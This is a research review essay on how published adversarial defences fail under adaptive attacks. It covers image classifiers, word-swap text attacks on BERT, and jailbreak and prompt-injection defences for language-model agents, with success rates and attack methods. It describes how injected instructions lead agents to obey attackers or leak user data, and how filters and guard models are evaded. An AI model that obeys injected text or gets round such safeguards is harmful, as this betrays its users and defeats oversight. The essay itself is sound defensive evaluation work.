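
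Some defences offered almost no protection when re-tested. One ICLR 2020 defence deliberately made gradients useless. The paper relied on attacks with few steps and on examples from a separately trained copy of the network. It reported 50.0% accuracy for the strongest version, which fell to 0.16% in the re-test. An ICML 2019 method claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples under the tested limit, but the final attack evaded it every time.

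The researchers who proposed a NeurIPS 2019 detector had built an adaptive attack that pursued four goals at once. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one goal would dominate the others. They also noticed that two versions of the attack had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, although their success rates normally differ by only a few percentage points. This discrepancy led them to a non-standard step in the code. Their own, much simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

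One ICLR 2020 defence uses a separate detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues thought its authors "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected it to survive. But the authors' own adaptive attack used some of its permitted change to the image to fool detectors that didn't matter. A better-aimed attack reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for the other. The defence partly failed, and its authors had made an honest and fairly competent attempt to break it.

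Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before publication. Twelve of the thirteen replied, all confirming that the attacks worked. All the teams had released their code or supplied it on request, which made the re-tests much easier.

The results show why reviewers can't accept a defence just because it survived an adaptive attack. A failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if it would probably have broken a weak defence. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of proposed defences are robust and always survive. If the authors' attacks would break 90% of the weak ones, a defence that survives has a 71% chance of being robust (0.20 / 0.28). If their attacks would break only 10% of the weak ones, the chance is 22% (0.20 / 0.92), barely higher than before the test. In both cases, the authors could truthfully write that their defence had survived an adaptive attack.

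Authors have an incentive not to attack their own defence too hard. This can affect even honest authors, since most people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. Tramèr and colleagues found that many authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. An attack reused this way is close to static, even if it was adaptive against the earlier defence.

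### What standard tests can fix

One response was to give everyone the same set of attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, ICML 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and doesn't require users to choose any settings. One of the four needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

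Using four different attacks helps because some classifiers almost completely resist one of them, but Croce and Hein found that at least one of the four always worked well. The variety also helps because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different pictures.

*RobustBench* (2020), published in the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, built on this with a public leaderboard. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy figure, so it can also record a stronger result from another attack.

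Standard tests prevent many ordinary mistakes. Authors can't accidentally stop the attack too early or choose bad settings, and they're less likely to introduce a bug if they don't write the attack themselves. Readers can compare defences fairly. Within minutes, reviewers who know little about attacks can ask for an AutoAttack result and look up how older defences did.

Standard attack suites such as AutoAttack can't replace an adaptive attack, because their attacks are static. Tramèr and colleagues state the general point as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but still isn't robust. AutoAttack's inventors had evaluated four of the thirteen defences. AutoAttack only partly broke two of those four, while Tramèr and colleagues broke both completely. It also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious images.

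A leaderboard can also create a false sense of security, because designers who keep adjusting a defence until its score improves may end up with one tailored to the suite's four attacks. Nor does a high score show that the threat model is sensible. Gilmer and colleagues' objection applies to a score of 70% under the small-change rule as much as to a score of 30%.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how much accuracy on unaltered images a defence loses. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but notes that it lists only robust models, with no ordinary ones for comparison. The newest robust models lose less accuracy than early ones did, but they are still substantially less accurate than ordinary models, especially on harder datasets with more classes.

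### AI-Guardian and Sabre

By 2023, authors and reviewers had a published checklist, a free set of standard attacks and dozens of broken defences to learn from. IEEE S&P then accepted two badly flawed defences in consecutive years.

The first was AI-Guardian (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, S&P 2023), which applies a secret transformation to each picture before classifying it. Its inventors argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to learn the secret, but they didn't test whether someone could work it out just by using the system. Carlini tested this in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) and recovered every part of the secret in all 100 networks he trained for the purpose. On MNIST, he reduced the defence's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The language model GPT-4 wrote the attack code under his instructions.

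Carlini said he chose AI-Guardian because a top security conference had accepted it and because it was "obviously insecure". Its inventors had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when every pixel could change by twice the full range from black to white. Changes that large let an attacker swap the picture for a different one, so a success rate below 30% means something was wrong with the attack. In some experiments, allowing larger changes also made the attack less successful. The 2019 checklist covers both problems.

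AI-Guardian's developers acknowledged that the attack worked. They had released their code, and they commented on a draft of Carlini's paper, which he published as a preprint.

The second case is Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that appeared at S&P 2024. It filters each picture before a network classifies it. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best previous defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that a line in the evaluation code had replaced the real gradient with a much less useful one. When he corrected it, accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

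The authors accepted this result but changed the defence three times, and Carlini tested each new version. The second version rounded pixel values. According to Carlini, the authors said that this step had always been part of the defence and wasn't important enough to describe in the paper. On CIFAR-10, Carlini's attack again reduced accuracy to 0%, though he had to train that network himself because the authors hadn't supplied one. On MNIST, his attack succeeded 21% of the time against Sabre, compared with 13% against a simple rounding defence from 2017.

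In late May 2024, the authors released a third version with a trained network. It appeared to be 90% accurate under attack until Carlini reduced that to 0% on the day of release. The fourth version, in June, had no rounding, and its accuracy fell to 4%. Carlini also doubted that this code had produced the published results, because the supplied evaluation gave 100% accuracy under attack when he ran it, while the paper reported 93%.

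Sabre had no adaptive evaluation, although its authors had described it as nearly as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. In their reply to Carlini's criticisms of the evaluation, which he printed, they said they had understood an adaptive attack as one that picks the most effective of several existing attacks for each image. They considered designing a new attack outside the scope of their paper, and said that attacks without gradients weren't part of their threat model. They also said that Sabre was more accurate under attack than without it in some experiments because it filters more strongly when it detects more noise.

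The misunderstanding about adaptive attacks is easier to forgive than Carlini allows. In their section on adaptive attacks, Athalye and colleagues had recommended running many attacks and counting the best one for each picture. But they also wrote that an adaptive attack must use knowledge of the particular defence, and the Sabre paper didn't say it was using another definition. The argument about gradients is weaker because, as Carlini replied, an attacker who can calculate gradients is free to ignore them.

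The authors' reply covers only the original evaluation, so the account of the later versions comes from Carlini alone. But he published the code changes for each break, so anyone with the right version can check them.

### Would security reviewers have caught the errors?

Security reviewers at IEEE S&P also accepted defences that were later broken, including defensive distillation, AI-Guardian and Sabre. The failures at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are therefore probably not mainly due to reviewers who don't think like attackers. In 2023, Carlini wrote that researchers had quickly broken the vast majority of such defences published at top conferences, and he gave examples from both machine learning and security.

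Of the three mistakes, accepting defensive distillation is the most understandable, because reviewers in 2016 had no checklist and few earlier failures to compare it with. Reviewers of the later defences had a checklist and more failures to learn from. Carlini wrote that Sabre's flaws "should have been easily identified by qualified reviewers", and demonstrated this by giving GPT-4 the checklist and pictures of parts of the paper. GPT-4's output included the implausible result that Sabre had apparently kept about 93% accuracy when an attacker could turn any picture solid grey.

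Requiring a threat model, as ACM CCS now does, wouldn't have solved the problem. Papernot and colleagues described a powerful attacker but tested their defence against an old attack. AI-Guardian specified what the attacker could and couldn't see but never tested whether the attacker could recover the hidden information. CCS also requires the evaluation to fit the threat model, which would have helped more if a reviewer had enforced it.

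Reviewers' expertise in breaking image classifiers probably matters more than the name of the conference. A network security specialist may know that attackers adapt but not what accuracy to expect when pixels can change by half their range. Machine learning reviewers can know this subject well. RobustBench thanks its NeurIPS reviewers for making its discussion of standardised and adaptive attacks more balanced. By 2020, nearly all the machine learning papers in Tramèr and colleagues' study had some adaptive test, while a leading security conference accepted Sabre without one four years later.

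Reviewers also have limited time to test defences. Carlini estimated that breaking a published defence usually takes a few hours and no new ideas, which is quick for an expert but a lot to ask of a reviewer with twenty other papers. Reviewers may also find a defence that claims near-perfect accuracy more exciting than one that claims a small improvement, although the smaller claim is more likely to be true.

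Security reviewers may still have a smaller advantage. They may have rejected many weak defences that machine learning reviewers would have accepted, and outsiders can't see those decisions. But the S&P cases show that acceptance by a leading security conference is not enough reason to trust a defence.

### Why there is no failure rate for each venue

Famous failures are a poor basis for comparing conferences, because researchers choose what to re-test. Carlini picked AI-Guardian partly because it looked easy to break. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences to illustrate different lessons. Carlini also wrote or co-wrote every re-test described here, so the record partly reflects what one researcher and his collaborators found interesting.

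The study of ICLR 2018 comes closest to measuring a real failure rate, because Athalye and colleagues examined every accepted paper that met their conditions. The failure rate was seven of nine (78%), or six of eight (75%) excluding a detection method that wasn't meant as a defence. The study covers only one conference in one year, and nobody seems to have done the same for a security conference.

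For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched more than 600,000 papers from the previous ten years and found 1,652 that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. By their count, researchers had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Hardly anyone has tried to break most of the other defences, so dividing thirty by 1,652, which gives about 2%, does not produce a meaningful failure rate.

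Many of those defences would also be hard to re-test. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another, but after a few hours' work on each, they could get only 46 papers' code to run. The other results weren't necessarily wrong, since the usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions. But re-tests over-represent authors who kept their code in good order, and these authors may also have been more careful about their evaluations.

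Carlini and colleagues observe that academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so researchers have little incentive to re-test defences one at a time. Published re-tests therefore tend to cover eight, ten or thirteen at once, and a defence that nobody groups with others may never be seriously tested.

AI agents could make it practical to compare IEEE S&P and ICLR defences fairly. In early 2025, the best agent tested by Carlini and colleagues broke 21% of the real defences in their collection, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. The same agent could attack every defence that the two conferences accepted in a particular year, with equal computing time for each, to show how many it breaks from each conference. Human experts would still need to examine the defences that survived, because an agent's failed attack is no better evidence that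 a defence works than an author's failed attack.

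## Adversarial text and attacks defined by similarity of meaning

Researchers who attack image classifiers can limit how much each pixel changes, but text has no equally natural measure of distance. Changing "good" to "food" alters one letter and ruins the meaning. "The film bored me" and "I found the movie dull" share only one word but mean nearly the same thing. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out that two pieces of text can't be indistinguishable unless they are identical. Anyone who compares an altered text with the original can therefore find the change.

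Many NLP researchers therefore required an adversarial example to be similar in meaning to the original text, rather than a small distance from it. An early example, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), introduced an attack, later called GeneticAttack, that swaps words for synonyms until a classifier's output changes. People in its human study still classified the altered texts correctly.

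### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became one of the most widely used text attacks. They presented it in 2020 at AAAI, a general AI conference. Their main target was BERT, then one of the best language models for classifying text. Given a text X and a classifier F, TextFooler looks for an altered text X′ such that

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

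Sim is a similarity score and ε is the lowest score allowed. The attacker can't see inside the classifier but can query it freely and get its confidence in each answer. TextFooler uses this confidence to find the most influential words, then tries replacing them with synonyms. Each synonym must be the same part of speech as the original word and close to it in meaning, according to a numerical model of word meanings. A second model checks that the whole sentence still has a similar meaning.

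The drops in accuracy were large by 2019 standards. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews and from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews, with about one word in six or seven changed. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 89.4% to 4.0%.

Jin and colleagues also had two native English speakers check 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. The judges' labels agreed with those for the originals on 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI examples. The judges rated similarity of meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. Jin and colleagues acknowledged some bad substitutions, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. They noted that changing "kid" to "girl" may not matter in a film review but can change the correct answer on SNLI.

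### Did the sentences keep their meaning?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Findings of EMNLP 2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues thought that many adversarial sentences shouldn't count as successful attacks. They proposed four kinds of constraint on altered text, from which researchers could choose to suit their purpose: it should keep the original's meaning, stay grammatical, share characters with the original, and not make readers suspect tampering.

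Morris and colleagues then asked crowd workers whether TextFooler and GeneticAttack preserved the meaning of the texts they changed. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 that the researchers had set. A grammar checker found more errors than in the originals in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

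Some of the altered sentences were absurd. TextFooler changed one review's description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification of the review changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might well have judged the altered version negative too.

Jin and colleagues' judges were more generous partly because they were asked whether two texts were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues argue that people call sentences similar when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

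Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler. They used human ratings to choose new minimum similarity scores, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, where 1 is the maximum, and added the grammar checker. (For words, Jin and colleagues' paper gives the original minimum as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues list it as 0.5.) The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, but the attack success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The word threshold accounted for most of this drop. Without it, the success rate was 53–87%, whereas removing the grammar check raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

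TextFooler had seemed better than GeneticAttack because it used looser constraints. When both searched under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

Another of Jin and colleagues' findings didn't replicate. They had reported that training BERT on TextFooler's examples raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each version of the data and found no significant improvement. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each version and seen a gain by chance.

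The low success rates don't show that BERT was secure. The thresholds were strict enough to make the average surviving sentence acceptable, so they probably also rejected many sentences that people would have accepted. The stricter attack could also swap only single words, and an attacker who rewrote whole sentences might have succeeded more often. But the criticism of the original examples seems right. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) independently found that most attacks produced unnatural language and often failed to preserve the correct label.

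Both sides agreed that TextFooler changed BERT's answers, but they disagreed about whether the altered sentences were grammatical and kept their original meaning. Security conferences rarely ask for evidence of either. The four-part threat model at ACM CCS and USENIX Security, for example, has no item on meaning or grammar.

Some security researchers do test their attacks with human participants, however. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists the human evaluations in 15 earlier attack papers. The largest, with 297 participants, was for TextBugger, an attack presented at the security conference NDSS. None of the others is known to have used more than 20 people, and DeepWordBug, from a workshop at IEEE S&P, used none.

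### What would a real attacker want?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, raised a different objection. In this EMNLP paper, they argued that NLP researchers had mixed up four uses of adversarial text:

- *security*, finding weaknesses that matter in deployed systems
- *evaluation*, testing how a model copes with unfamiliar but legitimate inputs
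- *explainability*, learning why a model gives its answers
- *augmentation*, creating extra training data to improve a model.

Jin and colleagues gave both security concerns and the chance to improve models as reasons for studying adversarial text attacks. Of the eleven attack papers that Chen and colleagues list, only three used a dataset on fake news or hate speech. The others used only tasks such as classifying film reviews, where it's hard to see what an attacker would gain.

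Someone who posts abuse online wants to get past the filter and still be understood, even if the spelling is clumsy. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small changes and keeping the language fluent. They also assumed that attackers see only whether the filter accepts a message, not the filter's confidence score. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) had already objected that word-swapping attacks were implausible for spammers, who would need to know how the model worked or have unlimited access to its predictions.

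To test their argument, Chen and colleagues assembled ten datasets on five tasks, including spam and toxic language, and called the collection Advbench. They also wrote a simple attack, ROCKET, which imitates the misspellings and irrelevant words in real posts, including some from Chinese social media. These are the results for one dataset of hateful posts, along with human ratings of how well each attack preserved the meaning of toxic text:

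| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning preserved (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack, another word-swapping method | 56.8% | 139.1 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, which misspells words (stronger setting) | 85.4% | 21.7 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1.98 |

BERT-Attack's success rate is misleading because most of the posts that passed the filter were probably no longer clearly abusive. ROCKET, a simple method, kept nearly all the abuse and needed far fewer queries, so it was much closer to what an abusive user would want.

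However, BERT-Attack had a higher success rate than ROCKET on five of the ten datasets, and no attack exceeded 6.5% on either spam dataset. ROCKET also changed the hateful posts by more than 1,000 characters on average, although the originals averaged only about 14 words. A platform could probably detect such large changes with a simple rule. Chen and colleagues tested only one defence, which was designed to spot swapped words, so they didn't learn how ROCKET would perform against a defence built for it.

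Fluency matters more to some attackers than to others. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they look natural. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, 378 people judged film and service reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. They suspected a computer had altered 60.3% of the reviews, which would be a serious problem for someone writing a phishing email.

TextFooler did better in the survey on preserving meaning. Participants gave the correct label to 85.9% of its altered reviews, not significantly below the 88.8% for unaltered ones. Across all nine attacks, they labeled 71.9% of altered reviews correctly.

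Estimates of suspicion depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) used a five-point scale. People thought 27% of altered sentences were probably or certainly computer-altered. If any answer short of full confidence in a human author counts as suspicion, the figure rises to 71%, but by that standard people were also suspicious of 61% of the unaltered sentences.

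### A test that needs no attacker

NLP researchers can answer Chen and colleagues by making claims that don't depend on an attacker. A model that classifies reviews by their meaning should give the same label whichever of two equivalent words the reviewer chose. Testing this measures *generalisation*, how well a model handles inputs that differ from those it learned from. For this purpose, grammar and meaning matter a great deal, because a garbled sentence may have no correct label.

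This is a good answer, and Chen and colleagues largely accept it, saying that well-made synonym swaps are very useful for evaluation, explanation and training. The software library's paper, *TextAttack* (2020), describes better models as the ultimate goal of studying attacks. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues list security as only one of three common reasons to study robustness and say that the reason should determine the evaluation.

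TextFooler isn't a good measure of ordinary generalisation either, because it searches for a wording that fails, while most users just write what they mean. As an invented example, suppose that a model misjudges 2% of harmless rewordings, and that a search tries 50 independent rewordings of each review. A model that is 98% accurate for ordinary users could then fail on at least one rewording for 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of reviews, which is the attack success rate.

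*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, uses a more suitable method. It tests a model on each multiple-choice question once in the original wording and once in a paraphrase, then reports the difference in accuracy.

Morris and colleagues give an example of what such tests can establish. BERT classifies the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative. Their stricter attack changes "film" to "films", and BERT then classifies the review as positive, although a reader would take both versions as advice not to watch.

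| Claim | Does the pair support it? |
|---|---|
| BERT's verdict can depend on a detail that has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion | Yes, one example is enough |
| BERT often misjudges reworded reviews | No, that needs many pairs that nobody selected because they failed |
| Someone could exploit BERT for gain | No, the pair doesn't identify anyone who would benefit |
| An abusive post could get past a filter | No, that needs a test on a filter, with the abuse still intact |

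If BERT had passed by classifying both versions as negative, the result would be equally limited evidence. It would show only that BERT could handle that change, and an attacker could still try misspellings or a complete rewrite.

### The same problem in larger models

Rewording still affects language models much larger than BERT. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models usually answer paraphrased questions more consistently, but that gaps remain. According to *Hallucination-R1* (2026), researchers mainly use paraphrases to test generalisation, by checking whether a model's answers stay the same.

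The confusion about purposes also persists. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) objects that "robustness" often means stable output under small changes, when the question is whether a model follows its developer's intentions. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) criticises vague definitions and notes that some robustness benchmarks treat copyright compliance as a security property. Part of the difficulty is new, because failure is harder to define for a chatbot, which can write almost anything, than for a film-review classifier, which has a few possible answers (*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, 2025).

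*Q-FAKER* (2025) tests an attack on Chen and colleagues' security datasets but still scores the quality of its texts with automatic measures of similarity, fluency and grammar. These measures are reasonable as a secondary check, but a similarity score can't show that a threatening message is still threatening after the attack has altered it.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) studies attacks on AI peer reviewers, where an author has an obvious motive to attack and needs the submission to read well to humans. It treats similarity scores above 0.97 as near-perfect preservation of meaning. But those attacks changed less than 1% of the text, and a submission could probably score almost as high if a crucial "not" were deleted.

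Some researchers now separate the two purposes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as 1 minus the risk under the worst permitted attack, and uses a separate measure of how little a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. On the security side, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, simulate content moderation with realistic limits on how often an attacker can query the filter. Their paper appeared at EMNLP, as Chen and colleagues' had, so NLP reviewers do accept work built around a practical attacker.

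The distinction between ordinary paraphrases and deliberate attacks matters most for *guard models*, which check whether a chatbot's answers are safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests whether a guard model gives the same verdict when another language model rephrases an answer without changing its meaning. A guard model that fails is inconsistent even when nobody is attacking it. Passing doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who keeps looking for a wording it will miss, because the test includes only ordinary paraphrases.

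## Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models are the best basis for comparing the three research communities, because all three communities publish defences against the same two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in prompt injection the attacker is an outsider who wrote something the model reads. The outsider can do more damage if the model is an *agent*, which can act through tools such as an email account or a calendar.

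### Two defences from security conferences

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at USENIX Security 2025, compares prompt injection to an old payphone trick. The phone network used to carry commands over the same line as callers' voices, so people could make free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. Engineers fixed this by giving commands their own channel. Language models have a similar weakness because they receive their instructions and the material they're working on as one piece of text. StruQ separates the two with reserved markers, deletes those markers from any outside text, and trains the model to ignore instructions in that text.

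Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can write anything in the outside text and knows the application's instructions but can't change them. They ran a wide range of attacks on 208 examples and counted an attack as successful if the model obeyed a hidden instruction to print a certain word. Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded much more often. One that uses a second language model to write and refine the attack succeeded 9% of the time on a Llama model and 36% on a Mistral model. GCG, a published jailbreak method that uses the target's gradients, succeeded 58% of the time on the Llama model and 56% on the Mistral model.

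StruQ also describes an adaptive attack that tried nine ways of getting round the defence's filter and succeeded at most 1% of the time. This attack did far worse than GCG, a warning sign on the 2019 checklist for image classifiers, so it probably targeted the wrong part of the system. StruQ reports the 58% in its introduction and describes the defence as "not yet fully secure".

Some of the same researchers then tried to fix it in *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024). They trained a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that followed the user's instruction over the one that followed the injected instruction. The paper appeared at ACM CCS 2025, and they filed it under "systems security" in the ACM's general subject list, which is separate from the conference's tracks. Their attacker had full access to the model and could inject text of any length. Hand-written attacks never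 succeeded, and optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. They concluded that SecAlign would work well against "unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) overturned that conclusion in less than a year. It tested both defences with their original evaluation method and models, using an attack designed around the internal workings of this type of model. The attack succeeded 75% of the time against a Mistral model with SecAlign and 57% of the time against a Llama 3 model. The attacker could add 25 tokens (short pieces of text) to the hidden instruction, compared with 20 in the original tests. With up to 35 tokens, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, and even GCG began to break both defences.

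The 20-token limit came from the original experiments. SecAlign's threat model had no limit, and an email has room for far more than 20 tokens. ACM CCS's 2026 call requires an evaluation to fit the threat model, so a reviewer could object to this gap without knowing how to build a better attack.

### Twelve defences re-tested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences, including StruQ and four others from leading conferences:

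- *DataSentinel* (IEEE S&P 2025) asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text probably contains instructions that distracted it.
- *Circuit Breakers* (NeurIPS 2024) trains a model on examples of attacks so that it resists jailbreaks.
- *MELON* (ICML 2025) runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the outside text.
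- *PIGuard* (ACL 2025) is a small classifier that flags suspicious text. Its developers trained it on harmless prompts and known attacks, and their title advertises fewer false alarms.

DataSentinel and MELON both depend on a secret, as AI-Guardian did. DataSentinel trains its defence against attacks designed to evade it, and reports almost no misses even under adaptive attacks. MELON and PIGuard test their defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated jobs such as booking travel. AgentDojo supplies only static attacks.

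According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers usually test defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by replaying known attacks or by running a general-purpose attack on a small computing budget. They consider this worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. Their own automated attacks used much more computing power, and the software used the defended system's response to each attack to improve the next one. For four defences, the attacking model also received the method section of the defence's paper. They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents by hand. They manually checked the successful attacks, in case the software's attacks had been scored as successful by mistake.

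These results are from the automated attacks. The AgentDojo rates are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Where it appeared | Test | Success rate in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | USENIX Security 2025 | Print a chosen phrase | 100% |
| DataSentinel | IEEE S&P 2025 | Switch the model to another task | Always bypassed, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
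| Circuit Breakers | NeurIPS 2024 | Harmful requests | 100% |
| MELON | ICML 2025 | AgentDojo | 89% |
| PIGuard | ACL 2025 | AgentDojo | 71% |
| RPO, an optimised safety prompt | Paper cited without a conference | Harmful requests | 98% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the text to trust | Paper cited without a conference | AgentDojo | 99% |
| Meta SecAlign, a larger model based on SecAlign | Paper cited without a conference | AgentDojo | 96% |
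| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | Online tutorial | AgentDojo | 95% |
| Protect AI Detector | Model released by a company | AgentDojo | 90% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | Open-source toolkit | AgentDojo | 94% |
| Model Armor, a detector | Google product | AgentDojo | 90% |

Nasr and colleagues write that most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign, for instance, had reported 2% on AgentDojo. StruQ was an exception and had already reported 58% for the strongest attack it tested.

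The attackers didn't always need to know how a defence worked. On a Llama model, the software got past MELON 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with it. The competition's organisers didn't tell participants whether a defence was in use, but at least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the software attempted. The software succeeded in 69% of them, and the best participant in 75%.

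### When doing nothing scores zero

The AgentDojo results also show how little a static test can reveal. In this selection, the last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

| Model and defence | Static attack | Automated adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
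| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Researchers who tested a useless defence on that model could therefore report a perfect score, even though an adaptive version of the attack would succeed three times out of four. Reviewers can easily catch this by asking for the success rate without the defence.

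Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without making the agent less useful. Nasr and colleagues say that prompt-based defences made the agents no more robust, which is right only for Gemini. The benefit on GPT-5 Mini may not last, since the researchers warn that results varied a lot between runs and expect a bigger budget to raise the rates for this model. Even with Spotlighting, an attacker who succeeds about half the time is a serious problem.

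Static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting combined with Meta SecAlign, a model that already resisted most static attacks. With Gemini, the static attack beat Spotlighting 28% of the time, so its weakness was visible even in the weaker test.

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. Security results alone don't show whether a defence is usable, because a detector that blocked everything would also stop every attack.

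### Why twelve cases can't rank venues

Nasr and colleagues chose only twelve defences, and not at random, so their results can't show which conferences publish better ones. Two of the defences came from security conferences, two from machine learning conferences and one from an NLP conference. The other seven were products, released models, a tutorial, and papers for which they cite no conference, though some may have appeared at one. Even with random selection, two defences from a venue where only a quarter were weak would both fail about 6% of the time (0.25²).

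Like Tramèr and colleagues, the researchers chose defences for variety, and they left out those in which the agent settles its plan before reading any outside text. In most of the study's scenarios, attacks on these defences would have been certain to fail. Leaving them out was reasonable because they suit only some tasks, but the result doesn't show that every published defence fails.

The tests also differed too much to rank the defences, so the results of 71% and 100% don't show that ACL's reviewers did a better job than USENIX's. The attack on StruQ only had to make a model print a phrase, while the attack on PIGuard had to make an agent carry out a task. Nasr and colleagues followed each original evaluation where they could, and they warn readers not to compare the defences.

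The communities also share researchers. Chawin Sitawarin helped invent StruQ and was later a main contributor to the re-test that broke it. David Wagner, who had helped break defensive distillation, co-wrote both StruQ and SecAlign. If someone with his experience can publish a defence that other people break within a year, reviewers who know how to attack defences will miss flaws too.

Nasr and colleagues published their re-test at USENIX Security 2026. They said they were carefully applying existing ideas rather than proposing a fundamentally new attack, so at least one leading security conference accepted such work as a contribution.

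### A similar re-test from NLP

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), published at an NLP venue, re-tested eight defences. Zhan and colleagues justified their adaptive attacks by citing standard practice in computer security and the 2018 re-test of image defences. The norm of testing defences with adaptive attacks had therefore reached NLP before Nasr and colleagues published their larger re-test.

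Zhan and colleagues tested common defences, such as warning the agent about hidden instructions or paraphrasing outside text before the agent reads it. They used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and 100 test cases. In half the cases the attacker wanted the agent to do something directly harmful, and in the rest to steal the user's data. Ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent. Training Vicuna on examples of attacks cut its rate to 12%. But adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents.

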